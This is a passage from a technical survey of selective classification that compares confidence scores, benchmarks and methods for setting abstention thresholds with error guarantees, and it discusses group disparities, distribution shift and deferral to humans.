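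The choice of measure can change which methods rank best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and the top three under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, one model had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes. Four of its 446 errors produced the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage, and the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled.

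AUGRC has its own bias. Generalised risk can never exceed coverage, so errors at low coverage hardly count. A user who plans to release only the safest tenth of answers may prefer AURC, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* uses E-AURC as its main measure, while *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. When the user knows the required coverage, the selective risk at that coverage is more informative than any of these averages.

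### Scores that compete with softmax response

Softmax response is easy to compute, but it uses only one number from the network's output, and ordinary training isn't designed to make that number predict errors. One group of methods instead trains the network to abstain. These methods give a classifier for C classes an extra output for abstaining, and the score is 1 minus the probability on that output.

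Deep Gamblers (2019) treats prediction as a bet. The network divides its probability among the classes as a gambler divides money among horses, and it can hold some back by putting it on the abstain output. The loss on one example is

−log(p_y + p_abstain / o)

where p_y is the probability on the correct class and o is the payoff, a number between 1 and C that the engineer sets before training. Suppose the payoff is 2 and the network can tell that one class is right 80% of the time, with the other 20% spread thinly over many classes. The lowest expected loss comes from putting 0.6 on that class and 0.4 on abstaining. If the class is right 95% of the time, the best split is 0.9 and 0.1. At 50% or less, everything should go on abstaining. A lower payoff makes the network more cautious.

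The payoff stays fixed throughout training. Self-Adaptive Training (2020) instead uses the network's own record on each example to decide where it should learn to abstain. For a number of initial epochs, the network trains on the labels as usual. After that, each example has a target t that moves gradually from the label towards the network's own predictions:

t ← α · t + (1 − α) · p

The loss is −[t_y · log p_y + (1 − t_y) · log p_abstain], where t_y is the target's value for the labelled class. Suppose an image is labelled "dog", but the network keeps giving "dog" a probability of only 0.2. With α at 0.9, t_y falls from 1 to 0.92, 0.85 and then 0.78, eventually approaching 0.2. As t_y falls, the loss puts less weight on learning "dog" and more on abstaining. This also stops the network from memorising mislabelled examples.

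An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points without changing the loss. An answer can be scored by averaging the networks' softmax responses. Suppose five networks have responses of 0.99, 0.60, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.66 on one image, and 0.85 each on another. The first network alone would rank the first image higher, but the average ranks the second higher, at 0.85 against 0.70. Another score is the entropy of the networks' outputs, which measures how spread out their predictions are and grows when they disagree.

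Other methods train a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. For example, ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class, since the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use. REG and SELE train the classifier on half of the data and use the other half to learn where it fails.

### Keeping the classifier and discarding the selection head

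The methods with a learned score still produce class probabilities, so softmax response can also rank their answers. Feng and colleagues ranked SelectiveNet's answers this way at both high and low coverage. For Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, they first removed the abstain output and recomputed the softmax over the real classes. None of this requires retraining. The table gives error rates on ImageNet100.

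| Trained network | Own score, 80% coverage | Softmax response, 80% coverage | Own score, 70% coverage | Softmax response, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 6.00% | 4.47% | 3.38% | 2.21% |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.21% | 4.52% | 3.30% | 2.58% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 5.20% | 4.46% | 2.71% | 2.33% |
| Ordinary classifier | – | 4.99% | – | 2.83% |

At 80% coverage, the system classifies 4,000 of the 5,000 test images. Replacing SelectiveNet's score reduces errors from 240 to about 179. An ordinary classifier makes about 200, so joint training improved SelectiveNet's predictions, but the selection head ranked them badly enough to cancel the benefit.

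The head may perform poorly partly because of how it is trained. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the head learns from losses on the training images. Networks often classify nearly all of these images correctly, so by the end of training the head sees few of the mistakes it is meant to catch. The head also has its own weights, so it can fail on new images even where the classifier does well.

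Feng and colleagues therefore recommend taking the score from the classifier. The results also support their view that these methods work because they produce better classifiers. Geifman and El-Yaniv also argued for joint training partly because it improves the classifier, but they saw the improvement as confined to the inputs the network will answer, while Feng and colleagues see it as general.

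Feng and colleagues' main evidence for a general improvement is accuracy at full coverage. Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, at 86.51% and 86.40%, beat the ordinary classifier there by slightly more than SelectiveNet did. SelectiveNet's figure comes from a network with a coverage target of 100%, so its training did not encourage rejection. The figure suggests that the additional heads help a little by themselves, but it does not show how the network trained for 80% coverage would do on all images.

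The other rows of the table are better evidence, because Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training have no coverage target and so don't concentrate on a chosen share of the images. With softmax response at 80% coverage, they come within 0.05 percentage points of SelectiveNet. On this dataset, at least, a network can gain about as much without specialising for a particular coverage. That weakens the practical case for SelectiveNet, which needs a new network for each target.

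Feng and colleagues also improved the classifier by adding a small penalty on the entropy of its predictions, which trains the network to put more probability on one class. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car, Self-Adaptive Training had an error rate of 21.34% at 70% coverage. Switching to softmax response lowered it to 20.70%, and adding the entropy penalty lowered it to 15.84%. The penalty also reduced the error at full coverage from 37.68% to 32.49%, so most of the gain came from the classifier.

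Softmax response isn't always the better choice. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 0.30% with its own score and 0.43% with softmax response, or about 21 and 30 errors among 7,000 answers. Feng and colleagues consider differences on CIFAR-10 too small to support conclusions, but the selection-head result on ImageNet100 is far outside the variation between runs.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

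Most papers that introduce a method test it on a few image datasets. Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark compares 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, in areas such as finance and healthcare, with coverage targets from 70% to 99%. The methods include SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, versions of these that use softmax response or the entropy penalty, ensembles of ten networks, and several error predictors. For each dataset, Pugnana and colleagues used the same network architecture for every method and tuned the hyperparameters automatically.

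To compare results across datasets of different difficulty, Pugnana and colleagues divide each selective error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. A value of 0 means the method makes no errors, and 1 means it does no better than that guess.

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
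| Ensemble with softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network with softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble with averaged softmax response had the best average rank at every coverage, but 8 to 14 methods, depending on the coverage and type of task, were in the top group, where differences were not statistically significant. SelectiveNet with its own score and Deep Gamblers were each significantly worse than the top methods at least once. On tasks with more than two classes, abstaining did not improve REG's results.

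The ensemble already outperformed a single network at 99% coverage. Lowering coverage to 70% reduced the relative error of both by about 36% on tasks with more than two classes. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that better classifiers account for much of the difference between methods. The ensemble also takes about ten times as long to train, which is a lot of extra training for a drop from 0.127 to 0.117. A tie in these tests doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. The benchmark also trained each method only once per dataset, so it measures variation in the test data but not between training runs.

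The methods come close to their target coverage. On two-class tasks, they met or exceeded it between 40% and 57% of the time, about what one would expect when a threshold is set from a finite sample. If a shortfall of up to two percentage points is acceptable, Self-Adaptive Training met the target 98% of the time on two-class tasks, and four methods always met it on tasks with more classes.

Nearly all methods abstain more often on the rarer class. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the minority class makes up at most a quarter of cases. They divided the minority class's share of accepted cases by its share of all cases, so a value of 1 means abstaining leaves the class balance unchanged. For SelectiveNet, the value was 0.946 at 99% coverage and 0.375 at 70%. At 70% coverage, it was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods.

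Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 200 of whom will default, and its system answers 700 cases. With a value of 0.375, defaulters make up 7.5% of the accepted cases, or about 53 people. The system abstains on the other 147, so it leaves 74% of the defaulters to the bank's staff but only 19% of the applicants who will repay. A low overall error rate can hide this imbalance. Pugnana and colleagues also worry that staff would treat an abstention as a sign of a bad applicant. Two methods, PluginAUC and AUCross, avoided the problem. Both choose which cases to reject to preserve the classifier's ability to rank the two classes, and their values stayed close to 1.

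Pugnana and colleagues also tested the methods when the user sets an error limit instead of a coverage target. They set thresholds with an algorithm designed to keep the error rate below that limit with high probability. With lenient limits, all methods had error rates far below the limit. The strictest limit was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. Under that limit, SCross, which estimates its threshold by cross-validation instead of setting data aside, had the highest average coverage, at 56%. The ensemble with softmax response answered 48% of cases, and its average error rate was about a third of the limit. REG's coverage was about 40 percentage points lower than SCross's, and its average error rate was almost three times the limit.

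No method rejected every input unlike its training data on all the datasets. The test images were random pixels, so an ideal system would answer none of them. On SVHN, most methods rejected nearly all the noise once the coverage target was 90% or lower. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images, most answered nearly all of it at every target. The best method overall was the ensemble scored by entropy, which answered 22% of the noise images on average. The ensemble with softmax response answered 35% on average, and 70% when its coverage target was 99%. However, entropy was worse than averaged softmax response at catching ordinary errors.

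### What makes up the gap to a perfect ranking

If a better score can't close the whole gap to a perfect ranking, it helps to know what else contributes. Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the selective classification gap that is the sum of five terms:

- Label noise. Some inputs don't determine their label, so even the best possible classifier gets some of the released answers wrong.
- Approximation error. The network is too simple to match the best possible classifier on the inputs it answers.
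- Ranking error. The score releases answers that are less likely to be right than others it withholds.
- Statistical noise. A finite test set gives an imprecise estimate. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.
- Imperfect training and distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training.

Changing the score for the same classifier directly addresses only ranking error. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of being right on half of the inputs and a 60% chance on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 75%. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one, would reach 100% accuracy. The best score computed from the inputs alone accepts the easier half and reaches 90%. A random score reaches 75%, which is 25 points below the perfect ranking. Ranking error accounts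 for 15 of those points, and no score computed from the inputs alone could remove the other 10.

The five terms overlap, so they can't give an exact account of the gap. A larger network, for example, usually reduces approximation error and also ranks its answers better. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, larger networks came closer to the perfect curve on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, and the gap was larger on images that human labellers disagreed about. The gap also grew with more severe corruption of the CIFAR-10 test images.

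Engineers often try to improve confidence scores by calibration, which adjusts them so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. But an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the gap. Some methods widen it, such as histogram binning, which gives all scores within a range the same value and so turns part of the ranking into ties.

Temperature scaling, the most popular calibration method, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs (logits) by a constant T before the softmax. This keeps the order of the classes for each input but can change the order of the inputs. Suppose a network gives one image probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two classes, and gives another 0.46 for one class and 0.03 for each of 18 others. At a temperature of 1, the first image has the higher softmax response. At a temperature of 0.5, the responses become 0.52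 and 0.93, so the order reverses. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most.

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 published ImageNet classifiers and found larger benefits from rescaling when they chose the temperature to minimise AURC instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with unusually poor confidence scores, minimising cross-entropy reduced NAURC from 0.441 to 0.351, while minimising AURC reduced NAURC to 0.202. Dividing each image's logits by a measure of their overall size, and using the largest result as the score, reduced NAURC to 0.170. This division acts as a different temperature for each image, so it can reorder the images more freely than a single shared temperature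 can.

These adjustments helped 58 of the 84 classifiers considerably. The rest, including the older VGG16, already had good rankings and gained almost nothing. Rescaling can repair a bad score, but only by changing the order of the cases. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune the best version on ImageNet. After tuning, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy, which again suggests that the classifier is the main thing to improve.

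### Two newer scores

The advice to discard SelectiveNet's selection head assumes that the head can't be fixed. Mishra and colleagues try to fix it by training it to agree with the classifier's own confidence. Their SYNC loss adds one term to the selective part of SelectiveNet's loss:

μ · (g(x) − (max p(x))^γ)²

Here g(x) is the selection value, max p(x) is the softmax response, μ sets the weight of the term, and γ sets how quickly the target falls as confidence drops. If γ is 1 and an image has a selection value of 0.9 and a softmax response of 0.5, the term pulls the two numbers towards each other. The table shows the resulting error rates on ImageNet100.

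| Coverage | SelectiveNet, selection head | SelectiveNet, softmax response | SYNC, selection head | SYNC, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.42% | 11.25% | 10.61% | 11.41% |
| 50% | 5.51% | 4.51% | 3.25% | 5.60% |
| 20% | 4.37% | 0.93% | 1.27% | 2.33% |
| 10% | 4.00% | 0.20% | 0.93% | 0.80% |

From 90% down to 30% coverage, the selection head trained with SYNC had the lowest error of the four. At 20% and 10%, the original SelectiveNet with softmax response was still best. SYNC also made softmax response a worse score at 50% coverage, perhaps because the new term pulls the classifier's probabilities towards the selection values as well as the reverse. (The error rates are about twice those of Feng and colleagues, and SelectiveNet didn't collapse at low coverage here, so the training conditions evidently differed.)

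Results on other datasets are less favourable to the selection head. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, SYNC lowered the head's error from 10.38% to 3.96%, but softmax response with SYNC had a lower error of 3.52%. The two SYNC results use different values of γ. On Stanford Cars the differences were small. With SYNC, a selection head can therefore be a competitive score, but a user still has to compare it with softmax response on validation data.

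Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, start from a result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that the best score for a fixed classifier is a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

The numerator is how common inputs like x are among those the classifier gets right, and the denominator is how common they are among those it gets wrong. If a certain kind of image makes up 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 3. If the classifier is right 80% of the time overall, its odds of being right are 4 to 1, and for this kind of image they are three times that, 12 to 1, or about 92%. Ranking by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking by the chance of being right, which Franc et al. had already shown to be optimal. Softmax response also gives this ranking if it is perfectly calibrated.

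Heng and Soh propose a new way to estimate the ratio. They separate the training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and compare how close a new input's representation is to each group. Δ-KNN measures this using distances to the nearest examples, while Δ-MDS summarises each group with bell-shaped distributions. Either can be added to a score based on the logits. The best results on images came from combining one of them with the margin, the difference between the two largest logits.

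Heng and Soh tested these scores on ImageNet and on mixtures of ImageNet with altered images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. For CLIP, a model trained on images and text, the average NAURC was 0.387 with softmax response, 0.200 with the margin alone and 0.163 with the margin and Δ-KNN combined. For EVA, a conventionally trained classifier, it was 0.264 with softmax response, 0.172 with the margin alone and 0.157 with the margin and Δ-MDS combined. Most of the improvement came from the margin, which needs no extra data or fitting.

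The gains were much smaller on text. For a language model classifying Amazon reviews from a shifted test set, NAURC fell from 0.401 with softmax response to 0.387 with the best combination. The margin alone was slightly worse than softmax response, at 0.410. The distance scores also need labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the training data contains few of these when the network fits it almost perfectly.

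## Setting the threshold and guaranteeing the error rate

After choosing a score, an engineer has to turn a goal such as "answer 75% of inputs" or "keep errors below 2%" into a threshold. To meet a coverage goal, the engineer needs only a sample of inputs, but an error goal also requires the correct answers, often for thousands of cases.

### Hitting a coverage target

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how far SelectiveNet's coverage misses its target when nobody adjusts the threshold after training. For comparison, they set an ordinary classifier's softmax-response threshold to give the target coverage on the training images. The table shows the resulting coverage on CIFAR-10 test images.

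| Target coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.3% | 60.2% |
| 75% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| 85% | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 87.7% | 76.4% |
| 95% | 91.0% | 82.3% |

Softmax response fell short of its target coverage by 12 percentage points on average. A network is more confident about images it has trained on than about new ones, so a threshold that releases 75% of the training images releases a far smaller share of new ones. SelectiveNet missed its target by 3.6 points on average, with too much coverage at low targets and too little at high ones. This is partly because, as described earlier, its selection values are fractional in training but become yes-or-no decisions in use.

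The remedy is to set the threshold on held-out inputs, which were not used in training. The engineer computes the score for n of these inputs and picks the value that a share c of them reach, which is the 100(1 − c)th percentile. With 1,000 inputs and a target coverage of 75%, this is the 750th highest score. The inputs don't need labels, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A hospital could use last month's scans before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses.

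Coverage on future inputs will still differ a little from the target, because the held-out inputs are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it differs by more than ε:

Pr(error in coverage > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 4.3 percentage points. Getting it down to one point takes about 18,400 inputs. (The SelectiveNet paper prints the inequality without the minus sign in the exponent. The right-hand side would then always be above 2, which is no limit on a probability. The paper's formula for ε is correct.)

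Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a threshold chosen before seeing the sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once with the same ε. Both inequalities give worst-case bounds. With a target of 75% and 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the coverage is only about 1.4 points.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the same step to adjust the five CIFAR-10 networks in the mismatch test described earlier. The next table gives all the error rates from that test.

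| Trained for | Used at 70% | Used at 75% | Used at 80% | Used at 85% | Used at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.55% | 0.88% | 1.48% | 2.65% |
| 75% | 0.31% | 0.48% | 0.85% | 1.47% | 2.63% |
| 80% | 0.34% | 0.55% | 0.86% | 1.42% | 2.40% |
| 85% | 0.37% | 0.54% | 0.84% | 1.43% | 2.47% |
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.58% | 0.79% | 1.35% | 2.43% |

The network trained for 80% coverage is within 0.07 points of the best network in every column. At 85% coverage, that difference means about six extra errors in 8,500 answers. On this dataset, one network with an adjustable threshold would do nearly as well as five separate ones.

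### Hitting an error target

An error target is harder to meet, partly because searching for a threshold favours lucky results. Suppose an engineer tries many thresholds on a labelled sample and, among those with an error rate below 2%, keeps the one with the highest coverage. Some of those thresholds will be below 2% only by chance, and the search tends to pick one of them.

Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), an algorithm from Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper, therefore compares the target with an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, m labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on, a risk target r* and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then runs a binary search:

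1. Sort the examples by score and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the examples at or above the threshold, and compute an upper bound on the true selective risk.
3. If the bound is below r*, lower the threshold to release more answers. Otherwise raise it. In both cases, move to the middle of the range that remains.
4. After log₂ m steps, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

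The bound comes from the binomial distribution. If the system accepts s examples and gets k of them wrong, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

Σ (s choose j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ˢ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ˢ = δ. For 500 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), so an error-free run supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the risk is at most about 0.6%. With five errors in 500, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 5.5% even for the error-free run, so the exact calculation is worth doing when errors are rare.

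These figures apply to a single threshold. SGR computes a bound at every step, and any of these bounds could fail, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps. With 1,000 labelled examples there are ten steps, and each gets a failure probability of 0.5%. The bound for 500 error-free cases then rises from 0.6% to about 1.05%.

The proof is loose in treating the ten thresholds as fixed, because each one after the first depends on the errors counted so far. A more cautious approach is to fix a grid of thresholds in advance and divide δ among all of them. With 100 thresholds, the bound in the example would be 1.5%. The user should also check the bound that SGR returns, because it can be well above the target if the score ranks examples badly.

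Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with δ at 0.001 and softmax response as the score. Their best-known result is for the top-5 version of ImageNet, where an answer is right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. With about 25,000 labelled images and a target of 2%, ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test images with an error rate of 1.89%, and VGG-16 answered 53.5%. When only the best guess counted, ResNet-50 answered 26% at the same target. These coverage figures are out of date because later networks are more accurate, but the error rate on separate test images was below the bound in all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target.

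SGR does not guarantee a minimum coverage, so a threshold that meets a strict risk limit may release almost no answers. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, jointly bound selective risk from above, coverage from below, and the net value of using the system, which is the benefit of released answers minus the penalty for abstentions. The user fixes the risk limit, the minimum coverage and a grid of thresholds beforehand. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns "infeasible".

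Low coverage makes risk hard to certify because few labelled cases pass the threshold. With a minimum coverage of π, the margin of error in a standard construction based on Hoeffding's inequality grows like 1/π. Yu and Liu's margin grows like 1/√π because it accounts for how much the losses vary. Lowering the minimum coverage from 100% to 4% therefore multiplies the standard margin by 25 and theirs by 5. On COCO, a dataset for labelling every pixel of a photograph, their method could certify coverage 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based method. The Hoeffding-based method did better on ADE20K, another such dataset.

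### Conformal risk control

SGR guarantees that its risk bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the risk averaged over possible calibration samples stays within the target, but it is less conservative and works with many kinds of loss.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a system that has a caution setting, λ, such that raising λ never increases the loss on any case. One of their examples is a model that lists the objects in a photograph. A higher setting makes the list longer, so the share of objects it misses can only fall. Given n labelled cases with losses between 0 and 1, the method picks the lowest λ for which

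(sum of the n losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit on the average loss. The extra 1 stands for the next case, which the method assumes to be as bad as possible. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 10%, the losses may add up to 99.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning the labelled cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then a random pick from the 1,000, so its expected loss is no more than their average, and the formula keeps that average within the limit.

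*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation is taken over the calibration data as well as the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average met the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it. Some of that spread comes from the test images, of which there were only 781. An engineer who calibrates once and then deploys the system gets only one such split, which may exceed the limit.

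Selective risk doesn't fit this method directly, because a stricter threshold can increase it, as happened between 60% and 40% coverage in the ten-case example. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 1 to a released wrong answer, 0 to a released right answer and α to an abstention. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. But raising the threshold past a right answer increases the loss on that case from 0 to α. The 2022 paper showed that when a loss can rise in this way, the ordinary rule can let the average loss exceed its limit by an arbitrarily large amount.

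One standard repair replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at any more cautious setting. For selective risk, this gives every right answer a loss of α, so the average loss can never fall below α. Adding the worst-case new input then pushes the average over the limit at every threshold, and the system releases nothing. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes a version that applies the repair to the average loss instead of to each loss. That version can release answers, but it omits the allowance for the new input.

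Angelopoulos instead measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any one labelled case. If removing a case hardly moves the threshold, adding a new case would hardly move it either, and the risk can exceed its limit, α, by only a small amount, β. The engineer estimates β by resampling the calibration data and then aims for a risk of α − β. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labelled images and an accuracy target of 90%, the estimate was 0.006, and the correction raised accuracy from slightly below the target to slightly above it. Learn-then-Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee as SGR does, was much more cautious. The theorem assumes that β is large enough, but nobody has yet proved that the resampling estimate is.

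Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the problem by controlling a different loss. Their system accepts inputs using one threshold, then returns, for each accepted input, every label whose probability reaches a second threshold. The loss is 1 if the true label is missing from this set and 0 otherwise. Enlarging a set never increases the loss, so ordinary conformal risk control works on the accepted cases. If 699 calibration cases pass the acceptance threshold and the limit is 10%, the true label may be missing from at most 69 of their sets.

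Selection can break exchangeability when the acceptance threshold is computed from the calibration cases alone, because the new case then has no effect on it. Xu and colleagues' exact method, SCRC-T, includes the new case's score when it computes the acceptance percentile, so it must repeat the calculation for every new case. SCRC-I needs less computation because it sets both thresholds once, and it adds margins of error to account for sampling noise. The two methods gave nearly identical results.

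On CIFAR-10, with 70% coverage and a 10% error limit, SCRC-I's sets left out the true label in about 9.6% of accepted cases and contained 2.45 labels on average. On retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease, the average set for an accepted case contained 2.57 of the five grades, so a doctor would still get a shortlist of about half the grades. Xu and colleagues also suggest searching for thresholds that give smaller sets, but their main theorem doesn't cover thresholds found this way.

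### What an average can hide

These guarantees all limit the average error rate over accepted cases, and they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Individual cases can be much riskier than the average. In the top-5 ImageNet test, raising the error limit from 2% to 3% increased ResNet-50's coverage from 59.35% to 70.96% and its error rate from 1.89% to 2.73%. These figures imply that about 7% of the answers for the additional 11.6% of images were wrong, even though the system's 3% guarantee was valid.

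An average error rate can also hide a group for which the system works badly. If a system releases 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, its overall error rate is 5%. But 22 of those errors could fall among the 50 answers for one small group, giving that group an error rate of 44%.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention tends to widen such gaps. It used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. In one, a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

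On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy improved less or got worse. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing average coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the model recognises hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

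To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers closest to zero, so the mix of right and wrong answers that remains depends on how many lie far from zero on each side. The table shows the results for three groups whose signed confidences follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The system releases an answer only if its signed confidence is at least 1 or at most -1.

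| Centre of the group's curve | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Group coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The top two groups both benefit, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 28 points. The bottom group has more high-confidence errors than high-confidence correct answers, so a stricter threshold lowers the accuracy of its released answers. Jones and colleagues prove that 50% accuracy is the dividing line for a broad family of symmetric curves, including these. Real curves can be asymmetric, and on three of the datasets the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

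They also compared each system with a hypothetical one that releases the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real systems did worse for the worst group, partly because of its low starting accuracy and partly because they withheld too few of its mistakes relative to its right answers. The later 44-dataset benchmark found a tendency to abstain on the rarer class, which is a different imbalance because it affects who gets an answer.

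The remedy they tested, group DRO, trains the classifier to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This made accuracy much more even across groups at full coverage, and the worst group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell. Small gaps remained on two datasets, and the method requires a group label for every training example, and these labels are often not recorded.

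If the calibration data has group labels, an engineer can also compute a separate error bound for each group, but the bounds are loose for small groups. For a group with 50 accepted cases and no errors, the 95% bound is 5.8%, about ten times the bound for 500 error-free cases. Each group can have its own threshold if the system has the group label for each new input, but many systems don't have that label.

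Some newer work guarantees results for several overlapping groups at once. Angelopoulos corrected predictions of reoffending so that they were right on average for Black, White and Hispanic defendants and for men and women. This removes consistent bias for or against a group, but it doesn't limit the share of wrong answers among the cases a selective system accepts. It therefore addresses only part of the concern that Jones and colleagues raised.

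### When the data change

The assumption most likely to fail in use is that future inputs resemble the calibration data. Suppose 90% of a system's accepted cases are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with an 11% error rate. The selective risk is 2%. If the system moves to a clinic where half of the accepted cases are hard, the risk rises to 6%, although the model and threshold are the same and coverage might not change.

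A larger calibration sample from the old clinic wouldn't prevent this. According to the theory summarised in *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee against every possible shift requires either assumptions about the shift or a system that may decline to act on some inputs. PQ learning, a framework from 2020, uses abstention. In a related framework, testable distribution shift, the learner can reject the whole new dataset if it looks too different. These methods have to compare the new inputs with the old ones, which a fixed threshold on a confidence score doesn't do. Likelihood-ratio scores can rank shifted inputs better, but they don't make an old threshold valid.

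Conformal methods have the same weakness. Widening the sets or intervals can restore their reliability, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that the intervals may become too wide to support a decision, and the system then needs a way to abstain. Abstaining requires a score that falls when the system has less evidence, and confidence doesn't always fall. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a confidence threshold can trade coverage for accuracy smoothly and still fail to reflect a loss of evidence in the video.

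Anyone running a selective system therefore needs to keep measuring it. Coverage is the easiest measure to monitor because it needs no labels. If a system set for 75% coverage answers only 60% of the next 1,000 inputs, the gap is too large to be sampling noise, and the inputs or the scores have almost certainly changed. But steady coverage is only weak evidence that the error rate has held, as the example of the two clinics shows, so someone also has to check a sample of the released answers.

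*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes how to do both in successive time windows. The operator obtains correct labels for a random sample of the inputs in each window and uses them to estimate the number of released errors per input. Dividing this estimate by the window's coverage gives the window's selective risk. The sample has to be random because a non-random source, such as user complaints, would miss errors that nobody noticed. A sample that includes withheld cases also shows how many correct answers the system withholds.

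If an operator computes a fresh 95% bound every week, the chance that at least one of 20 independent bounds is wrong can be as high as 64%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* instead uses an anytime-valid bound, which keeps its stated confidence however often the operator checks. Where group labels exist, the operator can also calculate coverage and selective risk for each group, though a clear result will take longer for small groups.

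When these checks reveal a change, the operator must set the threshold again on recent inputs, with new labels if the goal is an error limit. Until enough labels arrive, the operator can raise the threshold as a precaution, but for a group like the bottom one in the table, this would make the released answers less accurate.

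## Deferring to a person or another model

Raising the threshold leaves more cases to a person or another model, and they make mistakes too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed training a model to account for those mistakes, and called this "learning to defer". In one of its examples, a model detects melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. If the model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, a system that considers only the model's confidence would pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

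### The system loss and the optimal rule

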